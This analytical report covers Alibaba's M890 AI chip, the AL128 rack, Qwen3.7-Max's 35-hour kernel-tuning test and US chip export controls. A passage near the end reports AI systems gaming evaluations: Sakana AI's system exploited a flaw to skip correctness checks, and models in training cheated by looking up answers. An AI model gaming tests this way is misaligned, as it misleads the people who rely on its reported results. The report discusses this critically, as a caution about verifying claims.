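If the M890's performance really tripled while its memory grew by half, it has only half as much memory per unit of performance as the 810E. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of agent workloads, memory filled up long before arithmetic became a limit, which would favor more memory per unit of performance. The M890's specifications also weaken manishklach's thesis that Alibaba bet on memory and links more than on arithmetic, since by Alibaba's own figures performance rose 200%, memory 50% and inter-chip bandwidth 14%. The jump from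 16 to 64 linked chips supports his view, because it quadruples the number of chips whose memory a single model can use at full link speed.

When Alibaba eventually named workloads for its threefold gain, it chose training for cars and robots. This is another reason to read "built for agents" as marketing for a general-purpose AI chip with a lot of memory, though the M890 may still be a good chip for agents.

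### Analysts' verdicts

Xie told reporters that the M890's memory and bandwidth figures were behind those of the major Western chipmakers. This is true of memory in their current products. Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X, both from 2025, have 288 GB, twice as much as the M890, though Nvidia's H200 has slightly less than the M890, at 141 GB. Unless Xie had unpublished information about the M890's memory bandwidth, he must have meant the bandwidth of the links between chips. For those links, Nvidia gives 900 GB/s for the H100 and H200 and 1,800 GB/s for the Blackwell generation that followed. Xie was more positive about demand, saying that Alibaba's chips were making headway with external customers and becoming one of the more popular Chinese platforms.

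The market research firm Counterpoint called the M890 a small but real contribution to China's self-sufficiency in AI. According to ServerNews, the firm said the chip did not truly compete with the H200 in raw performance but did not need to, because it was a worthy substitute on the Chinese market. Counterpoint's reservation was that it was unclear how many chips Alibaba could get from Chinese factories.

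The first half of this verdict fits all the speed estimates. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* puts a rival chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, at about 76% of the H200's processing performance and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. The speed estimates would put the M890 at between 30 and 72% of the H200's processing performance, so it probably trails Huawei's chip as well. There is no comparable figure for the M890's memory bandwidth.

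Whether the M890 can substitute for the H200 depends partly on what Chinese companies can buy. When the M890 came out, Washington had cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. While the H200 remains unavailable, the M890 is an adequate substitute for running models, because customers can rent it and its memory is as large as the H200's, although it is slower. It is a weaker substitute for training frontier models, where arithmetic speed matters more and a customer would need perhaps two or three M890s to replace each H200.

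The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* describes the M890 as positioned against the H100 generation and says it is closer to the H100 than to Nvidia's newest chip. That is true, but on the estimates above the M890 has at best 72% of the H100's arithmetic speed. It has more memory, with 144 GB to the H100's 80 GB.

### When the chip became available

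Alibaba has announced the M890's availability several times, meaning something different each time. On 20 May it said the AL128 server was "now available" through Bailian. Bailian is a platform for using models, so this probably meant that customers could send requests to models running on M890s. They could not yet rent the chips themselves on the public cloud.

In July Alibaba presented a cloud service with 64 linked M890s at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) described this as a launch, but *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点，支持64卡互联与十万亿参数MoE推理* (钟, 2026) reported that companies would be able to try it in the second half of the year.

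Sales began in the Ulanqab region of Inner Mongolia on 11 or 12 August, depending on the account. TechRadar reports that Alibaba had not previously sold such capacity directly through its public cloud. It also says that only users in Inner Mongolia can rent the chips. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because a cloud region is where the servers are, and customers use them remotely. According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026), two large models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, were already running on these machines for users.

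On 20 August Alibaba announced that the M890 was in commercial use. 聯合新聞網's *阿里平頭哥真武M890晶片商業化 已有650家外部客戶使用* (2026) reports that the chip has more than 650 external customers, but that number almost certainly covers all Zhenwu chips. It would be remarkable for the M890 alone, which had been on sale for little more than a week, and it covers all Zhenwu chips in a September article, *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026).

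That month Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would start bringing its supernodes (groups of tightly linked accelerators) online at commercial scale in the current quarter, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*. 赵 describes M890 supernodes as already in large-scale use at that time. Neither article gives the number of chips. For a company that wants to rent M890s and run its own software on them, the relevant date is mid-August 2026.

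## The Panjiu AL128, a server that joins 128 chips

The AL128 holds 128 M890s with a total of 18.4 TB of memory in one rack, but it probably links them at full speed only within each of two groups of 64. Alibaba showed the rack in September 2025 and added its own chip and switch in May 2026. The "petabyte-per second" internal bandwidth it claims is about ten times too high for M890s, and Alibaba probably meant petabits.

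### Why a large model needs many chips

A model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB in FP8, which fills 14 M890s, and users' contexts need additional memory. In a technical article on the AL128, Alibaba Cloud wrote that Qwen3-Max, a model with more than one trillion parameters, can answer a request on 8 to 32 chips. It recommended 32 to 128, partly because long sessions need so much memory.

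Engineers mainly use two methods to divide a model among chips within a supernode. The first, tensor parallelism, cuts each matrix into pieces, and every chip multiplies the incoming data by its own piece. Each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips must exchange their parts and add them up. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the 94-layer example above, this exchange happens 188 times per token.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. It keeps each expert (one of the small sub-networks) whole and puts different experts on different chips. In every layer, the chip working on a token sends its intermediate data to the chips that hold the experts the model has picked, and they send back their results. Qwen3-235B-A22B picks 8 of its 128 experts each time, and the data for one token consist of 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. If all eight experts are on other chips, this makes:

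8 experts × 8,192 bytes × 2 (there and back) × 94 layers ≈ 12.3 MB per token

Tensor parallelism on four chips moves at least 9.2 MB per token, about three quarters as much as expert parallelism. The combined results total only 1.5 MB, but each exchange takes at least six transfers to add up the parts from the four chips and send the sum to all of them. Traffic from expert parallelism is also less regular, because the choice of experts depends on the text.

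Newer models tend to have more experts. According to Alibaba Cloud's *UPN512技术架构白皮书v1.0* (2025), a white paper on linking accelerators, Mixtral-8x7B has 8, Qwen3 has 128 and DeepSeek-V3 has 256. The company cites this trend as a reason to link more chips closely.

### What a slow link costs

Chips may sit idle while they wait for data. If 64 M890s use expert parallelism to process a 131,072-token prompt with Qwen3-235B-A22B, the arithmetic takes 0.8 to 1.4 seconds at 356 to 600 TFLOPS per chip, two of the estimates above. Each chip also has to send about 25 GB and receive the same amount.

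A 400 Gbit/s network card moves 50 GB per second in each direction, so the transfer would take half a second. The M890's own links probably move 400 GB per second in each direction, which would cut the transfer to 0.06 seconds. The chips would be idle for 26 to 38% of the time with the network card and 4 to 7% with the faster links. Software can hide some of the delay by computing one part of the prompt while transferring another.

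When a model generates an answer, latency matters more than bandwidth. 中华网's *磐久超节点服务器再获行业认可 UALink开放生态持续发展* (2026) reports measurements that the chip company Astera Labs presented at a forum on UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators. The version of the standard released in April 2026 lets the switch itself add up the partial results. According to Astera Labs, this reduces the operation's latency from about 9.6 to 0.9 microseconds.

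The difference is large for Qwen3-235B-A22B. If sixteen M890s divide a full-length session evenly, each has to read about 3 GB of memory per token, which takes 0.6 to 1.2 milliseconds, depending on the memory bandwidth. The 188 exchanges would add 1.8 milliseconds at 9.6 microseconds each, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If each exchange took 0.9 microseconds instead, they would add only 0.17 milliseconds. These estimates are rough because the article does not give the measurement conditions.

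The latency Alibaba quotes for its hardware is much lower still. 钟 reports less than 150 nanoseconds between two chips, and Chen, in *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, puts the server's latency at the hundred-nanosecond level. But combining results from many chips takes longer than sending a message between two, since they must also wait for the slowest one. Alibaba has not said whether its switch can add the results together.

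Huawei says a cluster of 100,000 chips uses only about 20% of its computing power on actual model work, with much of the rest idle while waiting for communication, according to 中关村在线's *以灵衢互联为核心，打造集群与超节点协同的新计算架构* (2026). Huawei made this claim while presenting its own interconnect, and such clusters are far larger than one rack.

A supernode reduces the waiting by extending the fast links to more chips. In a conventional server with eight accelerators, a processor controls the network cards that carry data to other servers. In a supernode, an accelerator can read and write the memory of any other accelerator in its group directly through a switch. This removes most of the network overhead, though an accelerator still reads another chip's memory more slowly than its own.

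### The rack from September 2025

Alibaba presented the AL128 at its Apsara conference in September 2025, eight months before the M890 came out. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases the new generation of Pangu 128 Super Node* (2025), which mistranslates the name Panjiu, describes a cabinet that holds 128 AI chips and supports several chip types. Alibaba's May 2026 press release lists the AL128 among its launches without mentioning the 2025 presentation. 陳's *百納秒超低時延！阿里雲峰會重磅發布平頭哥真武M890晶片 性能是前一代的3倍* (2026) correctly describes the server as a continuation of the existing AL128 architecture.

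The main changes in 2026 were the M890 and a switch chip from T-Head, the ICN Switch 1.0. Alibaba Cloud executive Liu Weiguang said both were already in use in the AL128 on the day of the announcement (經濟通, *【ＡＩ】阿里雲發布平頭哥真武M890及ICN Switch互聯芯片*, 2026). The 2025 design used ALink switches, which support the UALink standard. It is unclear whether the ICN Switch also supports UALink.

The accelerators are on the left side of the rack, in an upper and a lower group of 64, and the processors and power supplies are on the right. In each group, sixteen boards at the front hold four accelerators each, and eight switch boards are at the back. The switch boards are at right angles to the accelerator boards, so every accelerator board plugs directly into every switch board without cables. Alibaba Cloud says that this reduces signal loss and lets technicians replace a faulty part in minutes instead of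 hours. An Alibaba employee told Li at a trade fair in November 2026 that having no cables also leaves fewer parts that can fail.

The AL128's cabinet is twice the normal width, so it holds 64 chips per standard width, fewer than the 72 in Nvidia's single-width GB200 NVL72 rack. 陳 also writes, however, that 128 chips in one cabinet set an industry record for density.

### How two groups of 64 make 128

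In its specifications, Alibaba promises "congestion-free communication" only for clusters of 64 chips, meaning that all the chips in such a cluster can exchange data at full speed at the same time. This suggests that the AL128's 128 chips work less like a single computer than reports from May describe. TrendForce, for example, writes that they operate as one, and 陳 credits the ICN Switch with making them one logical node.

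Alibaba Cloud's article on the 2025 design explains this limit. Each message passes through only one switch, which keeps latency low, so every switch needs a port for each chip in the group. Switches with 64 ports therefore limit a group to 64 chips. The company planned to support a single group of 128 chips later, but said this would require 128-port switches.

The ICN Switch 1.0 most likely has 64 ports. The eight ports that ServerNews reports for each M890 run at 100 GB/s (800 Gbit/s), or 400 Gbit/s in each direction if that figure counts both. Makers of switches usually count one direction only, so a switch with one such port for each of 64 chips would have a capacity of:

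64 ports × 400 Gbit/s = 25.6 Tbit/s

This is the exact capacity Alibaba gives for the ICN Switch 1.0. Eight of these switches, one for each port on the chip, would connect a whole group, and the 2025 design has eight switch boards per group. The match is good evidence for this layout, but the layout is an inference because T-Head has not published a diagram. Alibaba Cloud's example also allows for sixteen ports per accelerator and two switch chips per board. The M890 would then reach 800 GB/s in each direction, which would contradict ServerNews.

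A 25.6 Tbit/s switch could also serve 128 ports at 200 Gbit/s each. Alibaba might therefore be able to build a single group of 128 with a different version of the chip, but it has not announced one. The AL128 most likely consists of two 64-chip supernodes in one cabinet.

Alibaba Cloud mentions connections between the two groups but doesn't give their speed. The design also includes an ordinary network between supernodes, with 400 to 800 Gbit/s per accelerator. That is 50 to 100 GB/s in each direction, or an eighth to a quarter of the probable speed within a group. If data travels between the two groups over this network, software should keep each model within one group where possible.

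Calling the rack one computer is also imprecise. In the 2025 design, customers can put 8, 16 or 32 accelerators under one operating system, so even a group of 64 would be at least two machines that share fast links.

Alibaba's next design, the Panjiu AL64, also has 64 chips per machine. 中华网's *全球首发SNPO光互连超节点服务器亮相云栖大会* (2026) reports that the company presented it on 22 September 2026. Its optical links work over longer distances than copper, and the system can extend to 1,024 chips without losing bandwidth. Messages between so many chips probably have to pass through more than one switch, an arrangement that Alibaba Cloud had dismissed a year earlier because it adds latency.

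### Petabytes or petabits

Alibaba's English press release gives the AL128's internal bandwidth as "petabyte-per second (PB/s)", and Mujtaba repeats the unit. Adding up the links of all the chips gives far less:

128 × 800 GB/s = 102,400 GB/s ≈ 0.1 petabytes per second ≈ 0.8 petabits per second

GMT8 Press's report on the 2025 announcement gives the bandwidth as "Pb/s-level", with a small b for bits. The rack's 0.8 petabits per second is close to one, so "petabit-level" fairly describes it, and the press release probably has the wrong unit.

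Two other interpretations come closer to a petabyte, but neither is convincing. "Internal bandwidth" could mean the speed at which the chips read their own memory, but even if every M890 reached 4.9 TB per second, the upper estimate above, the total would be only 0.6 petabytes per second. The figure could also describe what the rack can accommodate. Alibaba Cloud reserved up to 28 Tbit/s of link capacity per accelerator, or about 0.9 petabytes per second for 128 chips, counting both directions. However, the M890 uses only about 3.2 Tbit/s in each direction, so most of this capacity is for future chips.

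### What fits in the memory

The 128 chips have 18,432 GB of memory in total, half of it in each group of 64. A model with two trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB in FP8 and about 1,063 GB in MXFP4, the M890's 4-bit format. The table shows how much memory is left for contexts. The last column converts this into sessions of 70,026 tokens, using Llama-3-70B's 23 GB per session. Zheng and colleagues found that this was the median input length on an agent platform. The session counts don't include the memory that the software needs.

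| M890s | Format | Parameters | Left for contexts | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | FP8 | 2,000 GB | 304 GB | 13 |
| 16 | MXFP4 | 1,063 GB | 1,241 GB | 54 |
| 64 | FP8 | 2,000 GB | 7,216 GB | 314 |
| 64 | MXFP4 | 1,063 GB | 8,153 GB | 355 |
| 128 | FP8 | 2,000 GB | 16,432 GB | 716 |
| 128 | MXFP4 | 1,063 GB | 17,369 GB | 756 |

A 64-chip group can hold 24 times as many sessions in FP8 as a 16-chip group, because the parameters fill most of the smaller group's memory but less than a quarter of the larger group's. The figures will vary by model, since many recent models store their contexts more compactly than Llama-3-70B.

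Four-bit parameters also increase capacity less in a large group. They quadruple the number of sessions on 16 chips but add only 13% on 64. An operator with 64 chips can therefore keep the more precise FP8 parameters and lose little capacity, although MXFP4 still halves the parameter data that the chips must read.

The AL128's division into two groups of 64 chips hardly matters for a model of this size. Each group can run its own copy, and the two copies together serve nearly as many sessions as one copy on all 128 chips. A single group of 128 would help with a ten-trillion-parameter model, which fits into a group of 64 in MXFP4 but not in FP8.

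Alibaba says it designed the configuration for the bursts of requests that agents produce. But in its article on the 2025 design, Alibaba Cloud justified the number of chips by the size of future models and the need for low latency, reasons that also apply to chatbots. It expected groups of 64 to 128 chips to be enough for most inference over the following three years, and models with more than 100 trillion parameters to need 256 to 512.

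### Who can use it

In May, customers could use the AL128 only through models on Bailian, but since August companies have been able to rent the accelerators directly. Alibaba rents them in units of 64 M890s, half an AL128, which is also consistent with a design with two separate groups. Larger jobs can combine several units over Alibaba's data-centre network. 钟 reports that this network supports up to 130,000 accelerators of different types in one cluster.

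Alibaba told Global Times that this was the first supernode in China to run models with more than two trillion parameters. The claim is plausible for a public service, since Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and already runs on these machines. But it is weaker evidence of technical leadership than it sounds, because few models that large existed before the summer of 2026. Huawei's Ascend 384 supernode links six times as many chips and should have enough memory for such a model. Global Times also calls Huawei's system the only Chinese supernode that has trained a state-of-the-art model, while both examples Alibaba named are of inference.

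By November 2026 Alibaba was also offering the service in Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region, according to Li. The Alibaba employee at the trade fair said that government bodies, companies, banks and Alibaba Cloud itself were using the AL128, some for training and some for inference. He did not name any customers or give the number of racks.

### Speed, power and price

Alibaba has made only relative claims about the AL128's performance and has not published a throughput figure, such as tokens per second on a named model. In 2025 Alibaba Cloud said the design improved inference performance by 50% over traditional architectures with the same computing power. In July 2026 钟 reported that a 64-chip M890 supernode had about 35% lower latency than a conventional cluster and about twice the throughput on a model with ten trillion parameters.

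These gains are plausible because chips can lose a lot of time on slow links. But neither source describes the test, and "traditional" could mean anything from a good modern cluster to an old one. The 50% figure also predates the M890's release and may apply to other chips.

Alibaba has not disclosed the server's power consumption either. The 2025 rack can supply up to 350 kW and remove up to 500 kW of heat, with up to 2 kW of cooling per accelerator. If an M890 used 400 W, as the press reported for the 810E, the 128 chips would need about 51 kW. At the 2 kW cooling limit, they would need 256 kW. Without a public price, outsiders also cannot calculate what a token costs on this hardware.

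### Comparison with Nvidia's NVL72

Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72. According to TechPowerUp's *CoreWeave Launches Debut Wave of NVIDIA GB200 NVL72-based Cloud Instances*, it combines 72 Blackwell accelerators with 36 Nvidia Grace processors. All 72 accelerators belong to one group. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the NVL72 and the estimates of 300 to 712 TFLOPS per chip for the M890.

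| | AL128 with M890s | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 128 | 72 |
| Accelerators in one full-speed group | 64 (probably) | 72 |
| Link bandwidth per accelerator | 800 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Link bandwidth, all accelerators | 102 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Memory, whole rack | 18.4 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Memory, one full-speed group | 9.2 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Peak speed in FP16 | 38 to 91 PFLOPS (estimated) | 180 PFLOPS |

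The AL128 has 38% more memory in total than Nvidia's NVL72 rack, but the NVL72 has 45% more than one of the AL128's groups of chips. The NVL72 also does two to almost five times as much arithmetic as the AL128 with just over half as many chips. TechRadar also writes that the AL128 is not faster than the NVL72.

The AL128 comes closest to Nvidia's system in link bandwidth. An M890 has less than half the link bandwidth of a Blackwell chip, but its arithmetic is probably only 12 to 28% as fast. The M890 therefore has more link bandwidth relative to its computing power than Blackwell does, so slow communication should hold it back less than slow arithmetic does.

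## Qwen3.7-Max and its 35-hour test on the M890

In a test that Alibaba presented together with the M890, Qwen3.7-Max worked for about 35 hours on one small part of the chip's software and made it ten times as fast. The model started from an open-source project's general-purpose code, although Alibaba's press release suggests that it beat the chip maker's own code. The open-source code almost certainly ran badly on the M890, but four other models sped it up less, so some of the improvement is due to Qwen3.7-Max.

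### The model

Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the Qwen team's technical account, said access through Model Studio would come "soon", and Qwen later posted on X that the service was available. Alibaba sells access to the model but does not offer it for download. Qwen3.8-Max has since replaced it as the flagship. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Agent-Native Innovations at WAIC 2026* (2026) dates the preview of Qwen3.8-Max to 19 July. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed in August.

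Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 92.4% and Claude scored 91.3%. The Qwen team measured these scores itself, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* notes that the team also designed several of the other benchmarks it reported.

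The team's charts compare the model with Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese rivals, but not with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 or any model from OpenAI or Google. *Qwen3.7-Max, China’s latest top model* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which did include those models, ranked Qwen3.7-Max fifth overall in late May. The model used 97 million tokens to complete the firm's tests, about four times as many as a typical model.

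### Kernels and CUDA

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. It sets which data each of the chip's processing units handles and when data moves between the HBM and the small, much faster memory inside the processor. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds. A poorly written one may write every intermediate result to the HBM and read it back, which leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

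A new chip needs many kernels because each operation comes in several versions. T-Head's libraries for the 810E cover matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and dozens of other operations. For matrix multiplication alone, they include separate kernels for different combinations of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers, and the fastest method also depends on the size of the matrices. For example, 100 operations in five formats and five size ranges would require 2,500 kernels.

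Nvidia's customers get these kernels with CUDA, the company's proprietary toolkit for programming its chips. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA. A company that changes chips must therefore find or write a replacement for every Nvidia kernel its programs use and check that the results are still correct. *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*, a Chinese white paper on software for domestic AI chips, lists the range of available kernels and the cost of migration among the factors that decide whether buyers accept a chip.

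Judging by T-Head's own documentation, The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* underestimates the technical difficulty of leaving CUDA when it calls the problem "less technical than habitual".

### SAIL and its compatibility with Nvidia code

T-Head's alternative to CUDA is a software stack called SAIL. Alibaba listed it among its launches in May 2026, and T-Head released it as open source on 18 July, according to Chen (2026) in *From Single Cards to Full Systems*. SAIL is the lowest of three layers in the 810E's software. The middle layer contains packages that imitate Nvidia's development kit, and the top layer contains adapted versions of common AI programs such as PyTorch and vLLM.

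Alibaba Cloud's *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, a programming guide for T-Head's 810E chip, describes the chip's software as fully compatible with CUDA. Programmers can recompile CUDA source code for the chip without changing it, but programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips do not run on it. This is a problem for customers who don't have the source code for software they depend on.

The promise of full compatibility is too strong even for source code. Alibaba Cloud's release notes promise only that "most" CUDA functions work. Alibaba Cloud's compiler guide covers CUDA up to version 12.9 but lists a number of exceptions:

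- Kernels cannot start other kernels.
- About 30 of the options of Nvidia's compiler have no equivalent.
- Some newer low-level instructions compile normally and then fail when the program runs, because the hardware lacks the feature.

By default, the compiler treats the chip as part of Nvidia's A100 generation from 2020, so kernels that depend on the H100's special features probably need rewriting. All these details concern the 810E, and the M890 may support more.

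Code that compiles can still give wrong answers. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* warned that some matrix multiplications on 32-bit numbers could produce incorrect results. A later version of the SDK could freeze at random when several servers exchanged data for more than 16,000 tokens, and T-Head had not yet found the cause. T-Head now says programmers can adapt SAIL to the main AI frameworks in under seven days. This may be realistic for getting a program to run, but Alibaba gave Qwen3.7-Max the separate job of making a program run fast.

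### The experiment

The task was to speed up Extend Attention, a kernel in the open-source inference program SGLang. Attention is the step where a model compares new tokens with the stored context. In the test, the stored context held up to 32,000 tokens, and the model being served predicted several tokens at a time.

The Qwen team gave Qwen3.7-Max a cloud server with M890s, a description of the task, SGLang's existing code and a script for evaluating each new version. It provided no documentation of the chip, no example kernels and no measurements of which parts of the existing code were slow. According to the team, the model's training had not included this hardware.

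Qwen3.7-Max then repeatedly wrote a version of the kernel, compiled it, ran it, and used the error messages or timings to decide what to change. In about 35 hours it made 1,158 tool calls and evaluated 432 versions. It fixed compilation failures and wrong results, looked for bottlenecks, and redesigned the kernel several times. It was still finding improvements after more than 30 hours. The final version was 10.0 times as fast as the original, as a geometric mean over several workloads.

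The M890 was probably more familiar to the model than this suggests. If its compiler accepts CUDA code, as the 810E's does, Qwen3.7-Max could write in a language its training had covered well. The Qwen team has not said which language the final kernel uses. The model still had to find out by trial how the M890 behaves, such as which ways of reading memory are fast.

### What "ten times as fast" means

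A geometric mean multiplies the speed-ups and then takes a root. Suppose a new kernel is 4 times as fast on one workload and 25 times as fast on another:

√(4 × 25) = 10

The ordinary average would be 14.5. Engineers prefer the geometric mean for ratios because one very large result distorts it less, but the geometric mean does not show how much time a user saves. If each workload took 100 milliseconds before, they would now take 25 and 4. The total would fall from 200 to 29 milliseconds, which is 6.9 times as fast overall. The Qwen team has not published the speed-ups for the individual workloads.

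The tenfold speed-up also applies to one kernel, not to a whole language model. TechNode (2026) mistakenly reported that the process made inference about ten times faster. If attention takes 40% of the time needed for each token, making attention ten times faster cuts the total by only 36%. LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026) reports that faster attention and mixture-of-experts kernels from the Chinese company Tencent together cut the time per token on Nvidia's H20 by 15 to 49%, depending on how many requests the chips handled at once.

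### What Alibaba compared the result with

Alibaba wrote in its press release that the new kernel outperformed "the chip manufacturer's official version" tenfold, which would mean that the model had beaten the specialists at T-Head, the chip's maker. The technical account, however, compares the kernel with "SGLang's official Triton implementation", and SGLang is not a T-Head product. TrendForce and The Decoder also describe the starting point as a reference implementation.

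The technical account is the better source because the people who ran the test wrote it and it names the code. The error may have come from the word "official". Huanqiu's *阿里云面向Agentic时代全面升级,发布全新“芯-云-模型-推理”技术体系*, a Chinese report on the summit, says the model beat "the official version" but not whose version that was, and someone at Alibaba may have assumed it was the chip maker's.

The press release also calls the finished kernel "production-grade". In the technical account, the Qwen team applies that description to SGLang's Extend Attention in general and does not claim that anyone has put the new version into service.

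### A strong engineer or weak starting code

The original kernel was written in Triton, a language that lets programmers write a kernel once and have a compiler translate it for each type of chip. How well the kernel runs depends on that compiler, and the M890 was so new that SGLang's developers could hardly have tuned their code for it.

The size of the gain implies that the original kernel was very slow on longer contexts. The Qwen team describes the task as memory-bound, which means that reading data takes longer than the arithmetic. With the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, the stored context of 32,768 tokens takes up 134 MB in each layer. At the estimated bandwidths of 2.4 to 4.9 TB per second, any kernel on an M890 needs at least 27 to 56 microseconds to read it. A kernel that leaves room for a tenfold improvement must take at least ten times as long, so it uses no more than a tenth of the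 available bandwidth. Short contexts are an exception because they may fit into the chip's internal memory.

Such gains are not unusual in young software. T-Head's engineers reported speed-ups of up to 33 times for one type of convolution on the 810E, and up to 230 times for convolutions on very large inputs. These gains reflect the slowness of the old versions more than the skill of the engineers who replaced them. On mature hardware the gains are smaller. Tencent's attention kernels for the H20 are on average 2.25 times as fast as two standard libraries on requests of mixed length, according to vLLM (2026), which is still a large improvement for code that many engineers have already tuned.

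The Qwen team gave the same task to four other models under identical conditions, so weak starting code cannot explain why some models did so much better than others. The table also shows how each model did on KernelBench L3, a set of 50 problems on Nvidia's H100, measured by the share of problems on which its code was faster than PyTorch's automatic optimizer.

| Model | Speed-up on the M890 | KernelBench L3 |
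|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.0× | 96% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.3× | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0× | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.3× | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.1× | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 98% |

Not just any change would have made the kernel ten times as fast, since Qwen3.6-Plus achieved only 10%. Persistence seems to explain part of the difference between models, since some stopped early. A session ended when a model made no tool calls for five rounds in a row.

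However, the team does not say how many times it ran each model, and luck could easily affect the result of a single run on such a long task. It also published no M890 result for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in the table that beat Qwen3.7-Max on KernelBench.

Both explanations are partly right, because the original kernel was slow and Qwen3.7-Max was better than its Chinese rivals at improving it. It is still unknown whether the final kernel is good by a human specialist's standards.

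The most useful test would compare the kernel with T-Head's own attention code on the M890. T-Head already had such code, at least for its earlier chip. Alibaba Cloud's *inference-xpu-pytorch 25.11* describes a T-Head software package from late 2025 that contains versions of FlashAttention and FlashInfer, the two libraries Tencent used for comparison. It would be impressive engineering if Qwen3.7-Max's kernel also beat those versions by a wide margin, but if it only matched them, the model would have spent 35 hours reproducing what T-Head's customers could already install. It would also help to know what share of the M890's memory bandwidth the final kernel uses.

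### Other kernels written by models

Models usually achieve much smaller gains when they start from good code. On KernelBench L3, Qwen3.7-Max's median speed-up was 1.98 times over standard PyTorch, which relies on Nvidia's well-tuned libraries. It could consult Nvidia's documentation there, but was limited to 500 tool calls per problem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve was improving code that Google already used at enormous scale, so its 23% gain may well be the greater achievement.

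Very large reported speed-ups can also be false. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. It soon admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that let it skip some of the correctness checks.

The Qwen team is familiar with this kind of cheating. It had Qwen3.7-Max monitor the training of models on programming tasks for 86 hours, and among 13,952 attempts the model flagged 1,618 cases of cheating, such as looking up the right answer on GitHub. For KernelBench, the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search for cheating, but the team mentions no such check for the M890 test. There is no sign that the tenfold result is false, but outsiders would need the kernel and the evaluation script to rule that out. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that no independent benchmark had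 yet validated the result.

### What this means for new chips

If models can write good kernels for a chip they don't know, one of Nvidia's main advantages becomes cheaper to copy. At 35 hours each, the 2,500 kernels in the illustration above would take 87,500 hours on a single M890, but only about four weeks on the 128 chips of one AL128. This estimate assumes each job needs just one chip and excludes the cost of running the model that writes the kernels. Even so, a chip maker could afford it much more easily than a team of specialists, who are scarce. The savings would recur for Alibaba because it plans a new Zhenwu chip every year, and each one needs its kernels tuned again.

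Kernels are the part of the problem best suited to a model, because a script can measure every attempt within minutes. A random freeze that occurs only when several servers work together is much harder to reproduce and test. Customers also need to trust that thousands of machine-written kernels give correct results on inputs nobody has tried. Even with models, programs still need to be recompiled, or replaced if they exist only in compiled form.

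Many of Alibaba's customers never face these problems, because they use models through Bailian and Alibaba handles the kernels. Compatibility matters most to companies that rent M890s to run their own software. Nvidia can use the same models, which are best at writing CUDA code, to improve its own kernels. But Nvidia's software is already well tuned, so it has less to gain than a newcomer whose code may be running at a tenth of the possible speed.

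## US and Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips

The M890 has a large market in China partly because Nvidia can't sell its best chips there. The US has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also turned away Nvidia chips that the US was willing to let Nvidia sell. In November 2026 the US extended its controls to Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Alibaba appears to have trained its most advanced models mainly on chips rented this way.

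### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule covered chips that combined high computing power with links to other chips of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so Nvidia cut them to 400 GB/s, kept the computing power the same and sold the result in China as the A800.

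BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped link speed as a test and added a test of performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The density test stops a manufacturer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay below the limit. The controls now covered the A800, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to replace it.

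### Total processing performance

The rules measure computing power as TPP, or TFLOPS times bits. Nvidia's H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is half as fast in FP16, but each number has twice as many bits, so the result is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts, excluding any speedup from sparsity.

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the thresholds for US export controls on chips. The strictest category begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the performance density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips that have either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

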